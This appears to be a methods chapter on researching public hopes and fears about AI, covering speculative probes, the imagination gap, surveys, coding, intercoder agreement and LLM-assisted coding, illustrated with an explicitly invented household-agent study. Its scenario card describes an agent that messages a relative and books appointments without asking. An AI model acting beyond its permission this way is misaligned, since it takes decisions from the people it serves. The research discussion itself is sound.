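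People's predictions of their feelings can differ from their actual reactions even in a laboratory. In *A pilot study investigating affective forecasting biases*, participants predicted stronger feelings, both pleasant and unpleasant, than they had when they went through the events in virtual reality. This difference could mean that text descriptions exaggerate feelings or that virtual reality dulls them.

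Greater realism is expensive, and it can also distort participants' reactions. Rahwan and colleagues ask when an elaborate simulation starts to produce demand effects, with participants acting out the experimenters' vision of the future, but they don't claim to know. They also accept that most of these methods help only with how participants react, so putting people in a flat with a well-built simulated agent is no use if the real agent works differently.

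### Near futures, moderate changes and advanced AI

Choosing the right subject can reduce the other two threats. Rahwan and colleagues advise studying technologies that almost exist, effects that appear quickly and changes of moderate size. They suggest judging readiness roughly by a NASA scale that runs from 1, where scientists have only observed the basic principles, to 9, where the technology works in its intended setting. They would start at about 4, a small prototype. They give credit cards, in-vitro fertilisation and 24-hour news as examples of moderate changes, and consider electricity and the internet too disruptive. An experiment could test whether people accept parents choosing an embryo's traits, but it couldn't easily measure how such choices would affect the stigma attached to those traits decades later.

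The household agent fits this advice, since companies already sell programs that act on people's behalf. Many of the questions people most want answered about advanced AI don't fit it, because mass unemployment, a loss of human control or AI that outperforms every expert would change nearly everything at once. Rahwan and colleagues recommend that researchers study AI by dividing it into narrower applications, such as self-driving cars or systems that decide which patients need care first.

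Testing each use of AI separately makes for better experiments, but some effects appear only when the uses are combined. A retired bus driver may be happy with an agent that pays his bills and with a council that uses AI to plan care visits, but fear that the council will cut his visits once it sees that he has the agent. Two separate experiments would find no objection to either use.

The advice also depends on near changes being moderate, which may not be true of AI. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project who expect AI to overtake top experts within a few years are predicting an enormous change. If they are right, choosing a near date won't keep the uncertainty small.

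Rahwan and colleagues begin from the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that a technology is easiest to steer early, when people know least about its effects, and hardest to steer once the effects are clear. An experiment becomes more trustworthy with each step towards a finished product, but waiting for a prototype leaves less time to act on the results. The sensible compromise is to use experiments for narrow questions about agents that nearly exist, and open probes for large questions, without presenting the answers to the large questions as forecasts.

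### Useful without being right

Supporters of speculative design can reply that its scenarios aren't meant as predictions. A scenario can help people decide what they would accept, whether or not it comes true. *From probability to plausibility in climate-risk scenarios* makes a similar distinction about climate change. It argues that a future's probability doesn't determine whether people can use it in thinking and planning, because they also have to be able to picture it, follow it as a story and treat it as a serious possibility.

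The self-driving car research is the best example of this kind of success. The Moral Machine collected over 40 million decisions from around the world, and Rahwan and colleagues say it contributed to a public debate that later informed policy. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Science Fiction Science* goes further and counts this research among examples of "impactful foresight". But influencing a debate doesn't demonstrate foresight. Researchers would need to compare what people said about imagined cars with how passengers treat real ones, and neither account reports such a comparison.

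An early probe might have helped with genetically modified food. Companies and regulators didn't anticipate the public's objections in the 1990s, and the resulting mistrust has lasted about 30 years. A probe could have shown that many people found the idea repellent, even without an exact forecast of sales. Rahwan and colleagues rightly add that nobody can know whether earlier research would have changed what happened.

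The defence has limits, because people can spend years debating a danger that never arrives, and one question in the nanotechnology surveys was about the uncontrollable spread of tiny self-replicating robots. Imagining a future can also make it seem more likely, so a vivid probe may leave its audience more certain about what is coming. Anyone who shows a scenario to start a debate should say plainly that it isn't a forecast.

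In the household study, the researcher asks participants for permission to contact them again if a bank launches an agent, and keeps the card, the questions and the dated answers. Suppose a bank reads the results and in 2029 launches an agent that asks before it sends any message. The nurse accepts it without complaint. Her original answer was useful to the bank, but nobody can check whether it was a good prediction, because the agent she objected to never went on sale.

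## Why fears come out more fully than hopes

People describe bad futures with AI more easily and fully than good ones, a tendency Vicsek and Pinter (2026) call the imagination gap in *Envisioning AI futures*. The nurse, for example, expressed her fear of the household agent as a short story about it noticing her drinking, while her hope began, "Book the appointments." A researcher who doesn't allow for this gap may mistake a transcript full of fears for proof that the public is frightened.

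### Sixty interviews in Budapest

Vicsek and Pinter's team interviewed 60 undergraduates aged 19 to 23, 30 between October 2021 and April 2022 and 30 between October 2024 and February 2025. None studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and none worked in IT. The interviewer first asked what the students associated with AI and robots, then asked them to imagine a good and a bad long-term future, however unlikely. The interviewer asked separately what they expected to happen.

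The bad futures had plots in which machines rose up, ruled as dictators or left people with nothing useful to do. One student described flames, people running away and a civil war between humans and robots, then added that this probably came from a film whose title he didn't know. About a third of the students used a title as shorthand, and one answered the question about a bad distant future with just "Like the Matrix!"

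The good futures were mostly brief and close to the present. Most only removed some chores, whereas most of the bad futures changed the whole of society. The most common theme in the good futures was convenience, with robots that cook, clean and wash the dishes, or a house that obeys spoken commands. One student said that health care, education and security would be better everywhere. A few students described a good future in detail, drawing on their own ideas, news about AI, games or the happy opening scenes of films in which things later go wrong.

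Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction without being asked about it, although only 15 said they liked it. Eight said it hadn't influenced them, and seven of those had brought it up themselves. Another student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

But the students didn't treat films as forecasts. Most thought that science fiction exaggerates real problems. They typically placed the extreme bad futures 100 to 200 years away and thought them unlikely even then, but they thought robot help around the house was achievable. A few disliked the gloom of the films so much that they became more positive about AI.

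OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two rounds of interviews. In 2021–22, many students had used nothing more advanced than Siri, which some didn't count as AI. By 2024–25, many had used ChatGPT or an image generator, and they drew less on films and talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions. The earlier students often assumed that AI would not match human creativity in the foreseeable future, but some of the later ones worried that it was already taking over art. Experience with AI also gave students ideas for good futures, though many still found these hard to imagine.

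The students were young, educated and living in one capital city, and Vicsek and Pinter don't claim that the results hold for other people. Different students took part in each round, which could explain some of the change. More seriously, the researchers themselves judged how fully each student had described each future, and they report no word counts or independent ratings. More than half the students said the bad future was easier to talk about. Vicsek and Pinter suspect that some of those who said the opposite were engaging in wishful thinking. They may be right, but this means they trust students' answers about ease more readily when those answers support the finding. The questions also combined AI with robots and the distant future, which probably brought films to mind more than a question about banking would.

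### Films, gloom about society and good reasons

Vicsek and Pinter argue that the students wanted good futures but lacked stories to build them from. The students named only a few hopeful examples from science fiction, including *Star Wars* and *Her*. But naming a film doesn't show that it caused the fear, because someone who already worries about losing control of machines can cite *The Terminator* as a quick way to express that worry.

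Films and interview answers may also both be gloomy because bad futures are easier to turn into stories. A single event can ruin a future, whereas a good future needs many things to keep going well. One of the students said that a world where everyone is happy has less potential for drama. If so, people would describe bad futures more fully even if they had never seen a film.

Film plots also explain little of what people write when they simply list their fears. In the American survey by Moreira and colleagues, the common themes add up to 493 mentions of fears. Only 68 of these, about one in seven, are about AI becoming uncontrollable or conscious, while more than twice as many are about jobs.

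People may also voice more fears because they are gloomy about society in general, with or without AI. In *Staying positive in a dystopian future*, Shrikanth and colleagues (2018) studied 691 people and found that Americans were positive about their own future but negative about their country's. The pattern also held for the distant future and in a Canadian sample. *Implicit intertemporal trajectories in cognitive representations of the self and nation* reports similar pessimism about the country in Britain, and only a weak link between people's outlook for themselves and for the nation.

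This tendency is hard to change. In *Do Emotional and Social Primers Change the Pessimism in Collective Future Thinking?* (Peña and Rajaram, 2026), American students first read ten neutral, positive or negative examples. They then had five minutes to list what worried them about their country's future and five to list what excited them, with the two lists in random order. The largest experiment had 498 participants.

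| Examples read beforehand | Average number of worries | Average number of hopes |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| Positive, such as a large fall in suicide rates | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Negative, such as food shortages | 6.2 | 4.9 |

Worries outnumbered hopes in every group. The size of the gap varied between groups, but those differences could be due to chance. Peña and Rajaram think that if people listed worries only because bad news came to mind first, the cheerful examples should have narrowed the gap at least briefly. They find it more likely that people rely on a shared idea of how a nation's story goes, in which wars and crises are normal.

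That idea isn't universal. Wang, Mert and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese anticipate their country’s future to be as bright*, asked 226 students and 220 other adults in China to imagine future events in their own lives or in their country. For events 10 to 15 years away, the students rated the personal ones 5.4 and the national ones 5.7 on a scale from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive). The other adults rated them 5.7 and 5.8. Earlier researchers attributed such results to strong national identity, satisfaction with the country and positive news coverage. Some participants may also have been reluctant to criticise their country.

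None of these experiments was about AI, but they suggest that asking people in many Western countries about society decades from now will bring out worries whatever the technology. The stories that Kieslich and colleagues collected fit this, since most of the good outcomes were personal. The household study's separate questions about the home and the country should therefore cover hopes and worries as well as preferences.

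People may also describe more fears because they have good reasons for them. In the survey *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose the three areas of AI risk that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 27%, followed by the concentration of power (24%) and disinformation (22%). These fears don't depend on film plots, but the experts could choose only among risks, so their answers can't show that fears about AI are better founded than hopes.

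A fear can resemble a film and still be reasonable. Vicsek and Pinter warn that people may dismiss a real danger because it sounds like science fiction. If the AI Futures Project's forecasters are right, the students who placed such dangers a century or more away may have been far too relaxed.

Still, good reasons can't be the whole explanation, because the Budapest students gave their fullest descriptions of futures they considered unlikely. Much of the gap is probably because people are gloomy about society in general and find it easier to tell stories about disaster, using details from films. The household researcher can check part of this by asking a random half of the online participants what they hope and fear for banking in general before mentioning an agent. If worries outnumber hopes by as much as they do in the answers about the agent, the agent is probably not the main reason for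 the gap.

### Hopes that people did not have to invent

In an older British survey, researchers supplied the hopeful stories. For *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019) questioned 1,078 people chosen to represent the UK population. Those who had heard of AI rated four hopes and four fears taken from Western stories about intelligent machines. One scale ran from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited), and the researchers counted scores of 1 to 3 as concern and 8 to 10 as excitement.

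| What AI might do | Meant as | Excited | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make daily life easier by doing more tasks | Hope | 29% | 13% | 48% |
| Transform medicine so that people could live forever | Hope | 25% | 21% | 19% |
| Strengthen the military with smarter weapons | Hope | 17% | 34% | 42% |
| Become the perfect friend | Hope | 11% | 30% | 18% |
| Replace people in jobs, relationships and socialising | Fear | 8% | 51% | 35% |
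| Make people prefer AI to human company | Fear | 8% | 51% | 18% |
| Let computers become more powerful than people | Fear | 7% | 45% | 30% |
| Make people more machine than human | Fear | 8% | 38% | 12% |

Two of the four supposed hopes caused more concern than excitement. A shortage of hopeful stories can't explain that reaction, because people didn't have to invent these futures themselves. Cave and colleagues suggest that people saw the danger behind the cheerful wording, such as a perfect friend replacing human ones. Some people may also never have shared the hopes, since there is little reason to expect everyone to look forward to smarter weapons.

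Easier daily life was the most popular hope and the one most people thought likely, and ease was also the main theme of the good futures in Budapest. In the British survey, though, only 14 of the 622 people who described AI in their own words mentioned science fiction. Most of the difference from Budapest is probably because the survey respondents were explaining what AI is, while the Budapest students were imagining disasters over a much longer conversation.

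The survey is now mainly of historical interest because it dates from before most people had used a chatbot. It also measured excitement and concern on a single scale, so someone who felt both strongly about AI medicine looked the same as someone who didn't care. Cantril had avoided this problem decades earlier by using separate questions.

### Why a long answer isn't a strong or likely fear

How much someone says about a fear depends on how easily it turns into a story, how talkative they are and how many follow-up questions the interviewer asks. None of these shows how much the fear matters to them. The cleaner's "I'd think I'd been robbed" is one of the shortest answers in the household study but probably one of the strongest.

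People in Moreira and colleagues' survey mentioned common fears 493 times and common hopes 284 times, yet they rated themselves slightly more hopeful than fearful. These totals leave out themes that fewer than ten people raised, but a researcher who judged the public's mood by counting mentions would probably still have got it backwards. People can say more about their fears because they have more of them or because they describe each one at greater length. Peña and Rajaram's students listed more worries than hopes, but they used about four words for each worry, no more than for each hope.

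Length is also a poor guide to likelihood. In the British survey, half the respondents were concerned that people would come to prefer AI company, but only 18% thought it likely. An expert whom Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* made a similar point about books on superintelligent AI. Their vivid stories make the subject easy to talk about, but they don't show that the greatest risk lies there.

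So the interviewer in the household study also asks participants to rate from 0 to 10 how much each hope or worry matters to them. The nurse gives a 9 to her unlikely story about the drinking. The bus driver talks for two minutes about criminals emptying his account, then gives that worry a 3 because the bank would refund him.

### Whether dramatic fears crowd out nearer ones

Vicsek and Pinter worry that dramatic, distant dangers draw attention away from current problems such as biased algorithms, lost jobs and misinformation. Their students said little about these problems, especially before ChatGPT was released. Critics of talk about existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) often make the same complaint.

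The best test comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions, all on one of three themes: AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read no headlines. Everyone then rated various possible effects of AI.

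The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the February experiment and by 0.25 in June. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose slightly, though the June rise was too small to be reliable. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, these ratings should have fallen. People also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

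The one exception was in May, when people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after adjustment for the number of tests, and the larger June experiment found no such fall. Together, the results are good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't make people care much less about immediate harms.

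They don't show that the same is true of an interview. People in a survey can give every danger a high rating, but an interviewee who spends four of five minutes on a robot war has one minute left for everything else. The Budapest students may have cared about misinformation but not had time to mention it. The interviewer can easily remedy this by asking, after the free answers, "And is there anything that worries you about the next year or two?"

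The experiments also can't show what happens in governments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts them as evidence against the idea that individuals get distracted, but notes that funding and regulators' attention could still shift. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) responds to one version of the distraction argument, that talk of extinction distracts from present harms by creating hype and investment. It suggests that ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the concern about extinction, and questions whether more investment would necessarily distract anyone.

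Nearer dangers seem able to hold people's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. They work for organisations that want the public to take more interest in AI policy, so they were looking for messages that would move people.

### Drawing out hopes

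The simplest remedy is to give hopes and worries equal time, as the household interview already does with five minutes for each. This makes the comparison fairer, but Peña and Rajaram's students also had equal time and still listed more worries. The follow-up questions need to match too, because interviewers naturally ask "And then what happens?" about a disaster but seldom about an easier morning.

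Vicsek and Pinter recommend backcasting, in which people agree on a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead to it. They have to say what the good future contains, who has to act and in what order. There is still little evidence that this closes the imagination gap. Vicsek and Pinter cite a study that Vicsek co-wrote, in which AI experts developed a vision of AI closely tied to well-being, nature and justice, but experts have far more material to draw on than the Budapest students did. The laypeople in Hohendanner and colleagues' workshops also worked backwards from a shared aim, so the method is practical with the public. However, neither study compared backcasting with asking people directly what they hope for.

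The interviewer starts from the agent the cleaner designed when she rewrote the card. It can make any payment on Fridays but has to ask her on other days. When the interviewer asks what would have to happen before she could have such an agent, the cleaner says the bank would need to know when her wages arrive. Before that, somebody would have to make banks offer the choice, "because they won't do it for me". The exercise turns a brief preference into a demand that a regulator could act on, but it doesn't show that she expects to get it.

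Group storytelling has more surprising results. For *Hopeful Failure*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2026) held two 90-minute online workshops with ten Black Americans. Participants took turns writing the introduction, climax or conclusion of stories, seeing only part of what others had written. The researchers prompted them to imagine a world in which AI coexists harmoniously with society and people use it as much as they want.

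In many of the stories, the AI failed. An assistant cooked the wrong meals and muddled a student's diary, and translation glasses couldn't understand a woman's accent. The characters often ended up using less AI or none at all, but they coped. The student bought a paper calendar, cooked and got help from neighbours. Basoah and colleagues call this "hopeful failure" because the hope in the stories lies in people's own abilities and communities. A researcher who classed every AI failure as a fear would miss that hope.

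The format probably encouraged the breakdowns, since a story with a climax needs something to go wrong. The workshops also began with a reminder of an earlier session in which participants had discussed AI writing tools that made them feel culturally excluded. That reminder may explain the glasses. The study had ten participants and no group that received a different prompt, so it can't show how much the request for harmony changed the stories.

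Working in a group may change how hopeful people are, but the evidence conflicts on the direction. *The Social Transmission of Optimism* (Bel-Álvarez, Garcia-Arch and Fuentemilla, 2026) found that imagining the future together made 179 participants more optimistic. *Collective Future Thinking* (Li and Szpunar, 2020) found that people produced more worries about their country when they discussed its future with others. Both are brief conference reports that don't explain the difference, so researchers can't yet rely on groups to correct for pessimism.

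### When a request for hope becomes a bias

Critics could object that all these remedies lead people to express hopes they don't hold. Asking people to imagine a harmonious future shows them what the researcher wants to hear, and imagining it may also make it seem more likely. A company could run a workshop like this and then announce that the public looks forward to its product.

Basoah and colleagues distinguish hope from "forced optimism", which silences criticism. Their participants felt free to write stories in which people gave up AI, so the prompt can't have pushed them very hard to be optimistic, though they might have been gloomier without it. The worry about forced optimism applies differently to weak and strong prompts. Peña and Rajaram's cheerful examples did not change the gap between fears and hopes, so they neither helped nor did much harm. If they had closed the gap, it would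 have been unclear whether the extra hopes came from the students or from the examples.

Helping people to imagine more is good in itself for a public debate, but it distorts a measurement of what they already hope. Vicsek and Pinter want good futures to circulate widely so that citizens can argue about which one they prefer, though they warn that such visions can reflect wealthy people's interests or serve technology companies' publicity. *What could be?*, a study of utopian thinking, gives their proposal some support. In that study, only people who had imagined a future they rated as desirable, beneficial, new and possible intended to act for change. However, people who already wanted change may simply have found such a future easier to imagine.

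In the household study, the researcher reports the hopes and worries that participants mention freely separately from those they add in answer to follow-up questions. Participants talk freely for the first three minutes of each five-minute block. The interviewer then asks the same two questions about whichever hope or worry they mentioned first: "What happens that day?" and "What had to change before that could happen?" In the invented results, the 24 participants mention 71 worries and 46 hopes while talking freely, and the follow-ups add 12 worries and 19 hopes.

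The nurse's hope gains the most. She describes a day off in spring when she has rung nobody and is at the allotment by ten, with her daughter complaining about the mud. When the interviewer asks what had to change first, she says the surgery would have to give the agent access to its booking system.

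## Analysing and reporting the answers

Every answer mixes the participant's own ideas with ideas from the probe, so the researcher has to separate them before counting anything. The nurse, for example, described her morning at the allotment only after a follow-up question.

### Coding three answers

Coding means sorting free answers into categories so that a researcher can compare and count them. Here are three invented replies to the online survey's question "What do you do next?"

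> Plasterer, 41: "Ring my sister and say sorry. Then find out how to make it ask me first."
>
> Retired teacher, 68: "Put the kettle on. One less phone queue. I'd want to know if my insurer can see I've been to the dentist, though."
>
> Student, 22: "Cancel the check-up. If they find something I can't pay for it."

The researcher splits each reply into separate points, gives each point a short label (a code), and then checks how much of the reply was already on the card.

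| What the person wrote | Code | Already on the card | What the person added |
|---|---|---|---|
| "say sorry" | Repairing a relationship | The message to the sister | The apology |
| "make it ask me first" | Permission | The words "without asking you" | The wish to change how it works |
| "One less phone queue" | Saved effort | The booking | The queue |
| "if my insurer can see" | Who sees the data | The dental bill | The insurer and the worry |
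| "I can't pay for it" | Cost of treatment | The check-up and the bill | Being unable to afford treatment |

The teacher's worry about the insurer is the best evidence of a concern already in mind, since the card has nothing about insurers or data. The plasterer's point about permission is weaker evidence, because he learned from the card that the agent hadn't asked.

The researcher codes the student's reply under cost, not as a fear of AI, because the student is worried about the price of dental treatment and might also have cancelled a check-up that a parent had booked. This reply is the easiest to miscode because cancelling looks like a rejection of the agent.

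After coding all the replies, the researcher groups related codes into themes, an approach called thematic analysis. "Permission" and "repairing a relationship" might both belong to a theme about the agent speaking for people. Another researcher could reasonably group "permission" with "cost", because both involve decisions that other people make and the participant has to live with. Vicsek and Pinter first read and annotated 60 transcripts, averaging 4,200 words each, and grouped what they found. On a second pass, they coded passages in software so that they could compare a student's claims with what the same student had said earlier.

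Codes can come from the answers or from a codebook, a list of codes with definitions. *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023) uses 2,407 interviews in which Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts talked about their hopes for their eldest child. Its codebook classes wanting the child to become a doctor as "ambition" and wanting the child to live with dignity as "aspiration". The household codebook needs a similar rule for "I'd want it to ask me". The researcher codes this as a preference, and adds a worry only if the person says what might go wrong otherwise. The researcher also counts people rather than words.

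### Whether two coders agree

Suppose two people separately read 100 answers and decide whether each one mentions losing control. Both say yes to 40 and no to another 40. They disagree on the remaining 20, with each saying yes to ten that the other rejects. They agree on 80% of the answers, but would have agreed on some of them by chance.

Each coder said yes to half the answers. If they had done so at random, both would have said yes to about 25 and no to about 25, which is 50% agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how far they improved on that:

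kappa = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6

A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean no better than chance.

When a code is rare, kappa can be low even though the coders agree on most answers. Suppose that, in 100 answers, both coders find the worry about insurers in four, each finds it in four more that the other rejects, and neither finds it in the remaining 88. They agree on 92% of the answers, but chance alone would produce about 85%, so kappa falls to 0.46. The low score is justified, because they agreed on only four of the 12 answers that either of them marked. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, found the same pattern in four of the 14 political science tasks they repeated. In those four tasks, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, and their three coders agreed on more than 85% of texts but had chance-corrected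 scores below 0.45. A report should therefore give the counts as well as the score.

A low agreement score often means the codebook is unclear. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote one codebook with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, agreement rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. The same three people coded the same texts both times, so practice may explain some of the rise.

Coders who agree may share a mistake, so a high agreement score doesn't show that they are right. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, had three trained human coders and five language models apply 72 codes to messages that teachers had sent to an AI platform. An education researcher then compared pairs of results without knowing who or what had produced them. The human coders agreed fairly well on when a teacher was planning an entire lesson. But when the two results in a pair differed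 on that code, the researcher supported it 56% of the time if a model had applied it and 32% if a person had. Liu and colleagues conclude that the human coders shared too narrow an interpretation of the code. Only one researcher made the comparisons, though, and another might have sided with the human coders.

Researchers disagree about whether to calculate agreement between coders. *Intercoder Reliability in Qualitative Research* (2020) calls the practice somewhat controversial but argues that it can make an analysis more systematic. *Inter-Coder Agreement in Qualitative Coding* warns that statistics showing only that members of one team agree with each other risk "creating the illusion of rigor". Whether the calculation is useful depends on what the study reports. A study that says 12% of people mentioned something needs a codebook that an outsider can apply with much the same result, so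 the household researcher gives the codebook to someone who hasn't worked on the study. If the researcher offers a theme as one interpretation of the interviews, a kappa adds little, and it is more useful to give readers enough quotations to judge the theme for themselves.

### When a language model does the coding

A language model can code 1,000 typed answers in minutes, much faster than people can by hand. Anthropic used its own model to code its interviews. Recent models are good enough for this if people write the codebook and check a sample of the coding.

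Nakamura and colleagues gave 13 models the same codebooks as their human coders. On the seven tasks where people were most consistent, the average agreement between people was 0.61, and 12 of the 13 models had agreement with people of between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven tasks, agreement between people fell to 0.28, and the same 12 models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. The models disagreed with one another mostly on texts that people also disagreed on. A researcher can therefore run several models and read the answers they code differently, which are likely to be the ambiguous ones.

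Those tasks had ready-made codes with yes-or-no answers. It is harder to assess how well a model invents the codes itself. In *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis*, Bergmann, Gheorghiu and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5.4 with human coders on 903 answers from a survey of doctoral students in Europe. Agreement was 0.61 for codes and 0.54 for themes, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means identical groupings. Agreement on codes ranged from 0.35 for a question about money to 0.85 for one that asked if there was anything else to add. Bergmann and colleagues consider this close to human consistency, which they put at 0.68, but that figure compares each person's codes with the same person's themes. Only one person coded each question, so the study can't show whether a second person would have matched the first better than the model did.

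Some classification errors are especially likely to distort a study of hopes and fears. When the polling firm Langer Research tested an AI tool on answers about what was going well in local public schools, the tool misclassified complaints that some people had given instead. In the household study, someone asked about hopes might write, "That it never gets hold of my bank details", and a model could record this fear as a hope. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025) found that older models had trouble with blanks and "don't know", an answer that the household interviewer deliberately makes easy to give.

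Models can also lose the unusual answers that make open questions worth asking. In *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026), a model produced fewer and broader themes than a human analyst. Themes that broad could easily reduce the retired teacher's answer about the insurer to "privacy". In *Large Language Models for Large-Scale, Rigorous Qualitative Analysis* (2026), a study of health services, model summaries often overlooked context and generalised from a few excerpts to a whole site. The researchers used a script to check that every quotation appeared in the transcripts, a precaution other studies could easily copy.

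A total can be correct even when many of the labels behind it are wrong. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, had a small model called Zephyr label 500 tweets, of which 215 were hate speech. The model's total was exactly right, but its error rates imply that it missed about 68 hateful tweets and wrongly marked about 68 harmless ones. Larger models probably make fewer such mistakes, but errors could cancel out this way with any coder, human or machine.

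Errors are worse when they affect some people more than others, because they create false differences between groups. Ashwin and colleagues found that the models' mistakes in the Bangladesh interviews varied with the characteristics of the person speaking. They used ChatGPT and Llama 2 models from 2023, so their error rates are out of date, but it is still necessary to check whether errors vary in this way. If a model misreads the cleaner's short answers more often than the nurse's longer ones, a comparison by income will be wrong even if the overall total is right.

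Researchers can also mislead themselves by trying several models or instructions and keeping the result they like. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested 18 models on 2,361 hypotheses that social scientists might examine. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. Choosing among the models and a few rewordings of the instructions could produce a false positive for 94% of the hypotheses where no effect existed. Newer models may do better, but researchers should still choose the model and instructions before seeing any results, and report every combination they tried.

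Researchers don't always check the measurements they get from language models. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, found 50 measurement tasks given to language models in papers from eight leading journals. Eight of the tasks had no reported check, and for 29 the researchers hadn't defined what they were measuring. Some checks used very small samples, in one case 50 of 68,000 posts.

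In the household study, two people hand-code 200 randomly chosen answers from the online survey without seeing the model's codes, and settle their differences. They then compare their codes with the model's, one code at a time, and compare the model's errors for people with and without savings. They can also use the sample to correct the model's percentages. In the invented results, the model finds the message to the sister in 15% of all 1,000 answers. Among the 200 checked answers, it finds the message in 16% and the people find it in 13%. The model's figure is therefore about three points too high, so the corrected figure is 12%. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists software that makes such corrections and adjusts the margin of error.

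### Views that a small sample misses

None of the 24 people in the household interviews objected to the booked check-up. The student in the online survey did.

If 5% of people hold a view, the chance that a randomly drawn person doesn't hold it is 0.95. The chance that nobody in a random sample of *n* people holds it is 0.95 to the power *n*.

| Random sample | Chance of missing a view held by 5% of people |
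|---|---|
| 20 people | 0.95^20 = 36% |
| 24 people | 0.95^24 = 29% |
| 60 people | 0.95^60 = 5% |

These figures are optimistic because they are correct only if everyone who holds the view mentions it. If only half of them do, the chance of missing it with 60 people rises from 5% to 22%. The figures also require a random sample, but most interview studies use volunteers. Suppose that 5% of the public distrust agents so much that they avoid studies about them, and that only 1% of volunteers share this distrust. A sample of 60 volunteers would then have a 55% chance of missing the view.

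Many interviewers stop when new interviews no longer produce new codes, a point they call saturation. This sensibly avoids taking up people's time for nothing. Repetition can also suggest that a pattern is widespread, as Vicsek and Pinter cautiously argue about the themes that recurred among their students. But interviewers reach saturation sooner when they recruit people from similar places, who repeat one another sooner, or when they use broad codes. A researcher whose only code for worries is "loss of control" could reach saturation by the third interview.

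Researchers who see themes as their own interpretations object to the idea of saturation itself. They argue that a set of interviews can always be interpreted in new ways, so the analysis has no natural end point. They would choose the number of interviews based on how broad the question is and how varied the participants need to be. Saturation seems most useful as a sign that a codebook works for the kind of people already interviewed, but it is poor evidence that nobody else thinks differently.

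In the invented study, interviews 16 to 21 add no new codes. In interview 22, a woman whose former husband used to control her bank account asks whether he could give the agent instructions. A researcher who stopped after interview 21 would have missed this danger. A design team should act on it immediately, although one interview can't show how many people face it.

### What a split-sample experiment can show

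To find out how much the tone of the story matters, the household researcher recruits another 400 people and randomly gives half of them a negative version of the card and half a positive one, with the same events in each. In the invented results, 90 of the 200 people who read the negative version (45%) mention losing control, compared with 60 of those who read the positive version (30%), a difference of 15 percentage points.

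Chance could have produced part of the difference. The standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary between repeated experiments, is

√(0.45 × 0.55 / 200 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 200) = 0.048, or 4.8 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 6 to 24 points. Because people were randomly assigned to a version, a difference this large is good evidence that the version changed what they wrote. It doesn't show which words caused the change, unless the versions differ in only one place. It also doesn't show that the negative version made people more afraid. That version may have reminded them of a fear they already had, or given them a phrase to repeat, so the researcher should check how many of the 90 added something that wasn't in the story.

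The calculation assumes that the replies from both groups were coded equally well. The tool in the Langer Research test made errors on complaints. If a model similarly missed ten complaints among the replies to the positive version, the true figures would be 45% and 35%, and the difference would be 10 points, with an interval from just above zero to about 20. People who check the coding should therefore sample both groups and not know which version each person read.

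The experiment doesn't show how many people would mention losing control if they had read neither story. It could be 20% or 50%, and there is no reason to expect it to be 37.5%, the average of the two groups. A third group that answered "What comes to mind when you hear 'AI agent'?" without a card would give a useful comparison, but the researcher would still be measuring only what people say in reply to that question.

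### What to report

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) lists what researchers should disclose with their results in *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026), including the sponsor, the exact wording and presentation of questions, stories and interview scripts, and relevant information participants received beforehand. AAPOR's *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (2026) proposes further disclosures for studies that use AI. A report on a speculative probe should cover at least the following.

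| Item | Entry for the household study (invented) |
|---|---|
| Exact prompt | The full card, "What do you do next?", and every follow-up question |
| Year | No year on the card, 2036 in the question about the country, and the date of each interview |
| Material | A text card, followed in the interviews by a software-generated picture |
| Order | First associations, the card, hopes and worries in random order, preferences, then likelihood |
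| Recruitment | 24 volunteers who answered an advertisement about household paperwork, 1,000 online participants and 100 people by telephone |
| Sponsor | Who paid, who ran the interviews, and any link to a company that sells agents |
| Unprompted mentions | What people wrote in their own words, listed apart from what they said after follow-ups or ticked on a list |
| Coding | The codebook, the agreement between coders, the model and its instructions, and the number of answers that people checked |

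A study can disclose all of this and still overstate its results in the summary, which is the part most people will read. Each of the three claims on the left below overstates the household results.

| Overclaimed sentence | Sentence that fits the evidence |
|---|---|
| "Half the public fears that AI agents will contact people in their name." | "After reading a story in which an agent messaged a relative without asking, 12% of 1,000 online participants mentioned the message in their own words, and 51% ticked a worry about such contact on a list of ten." |
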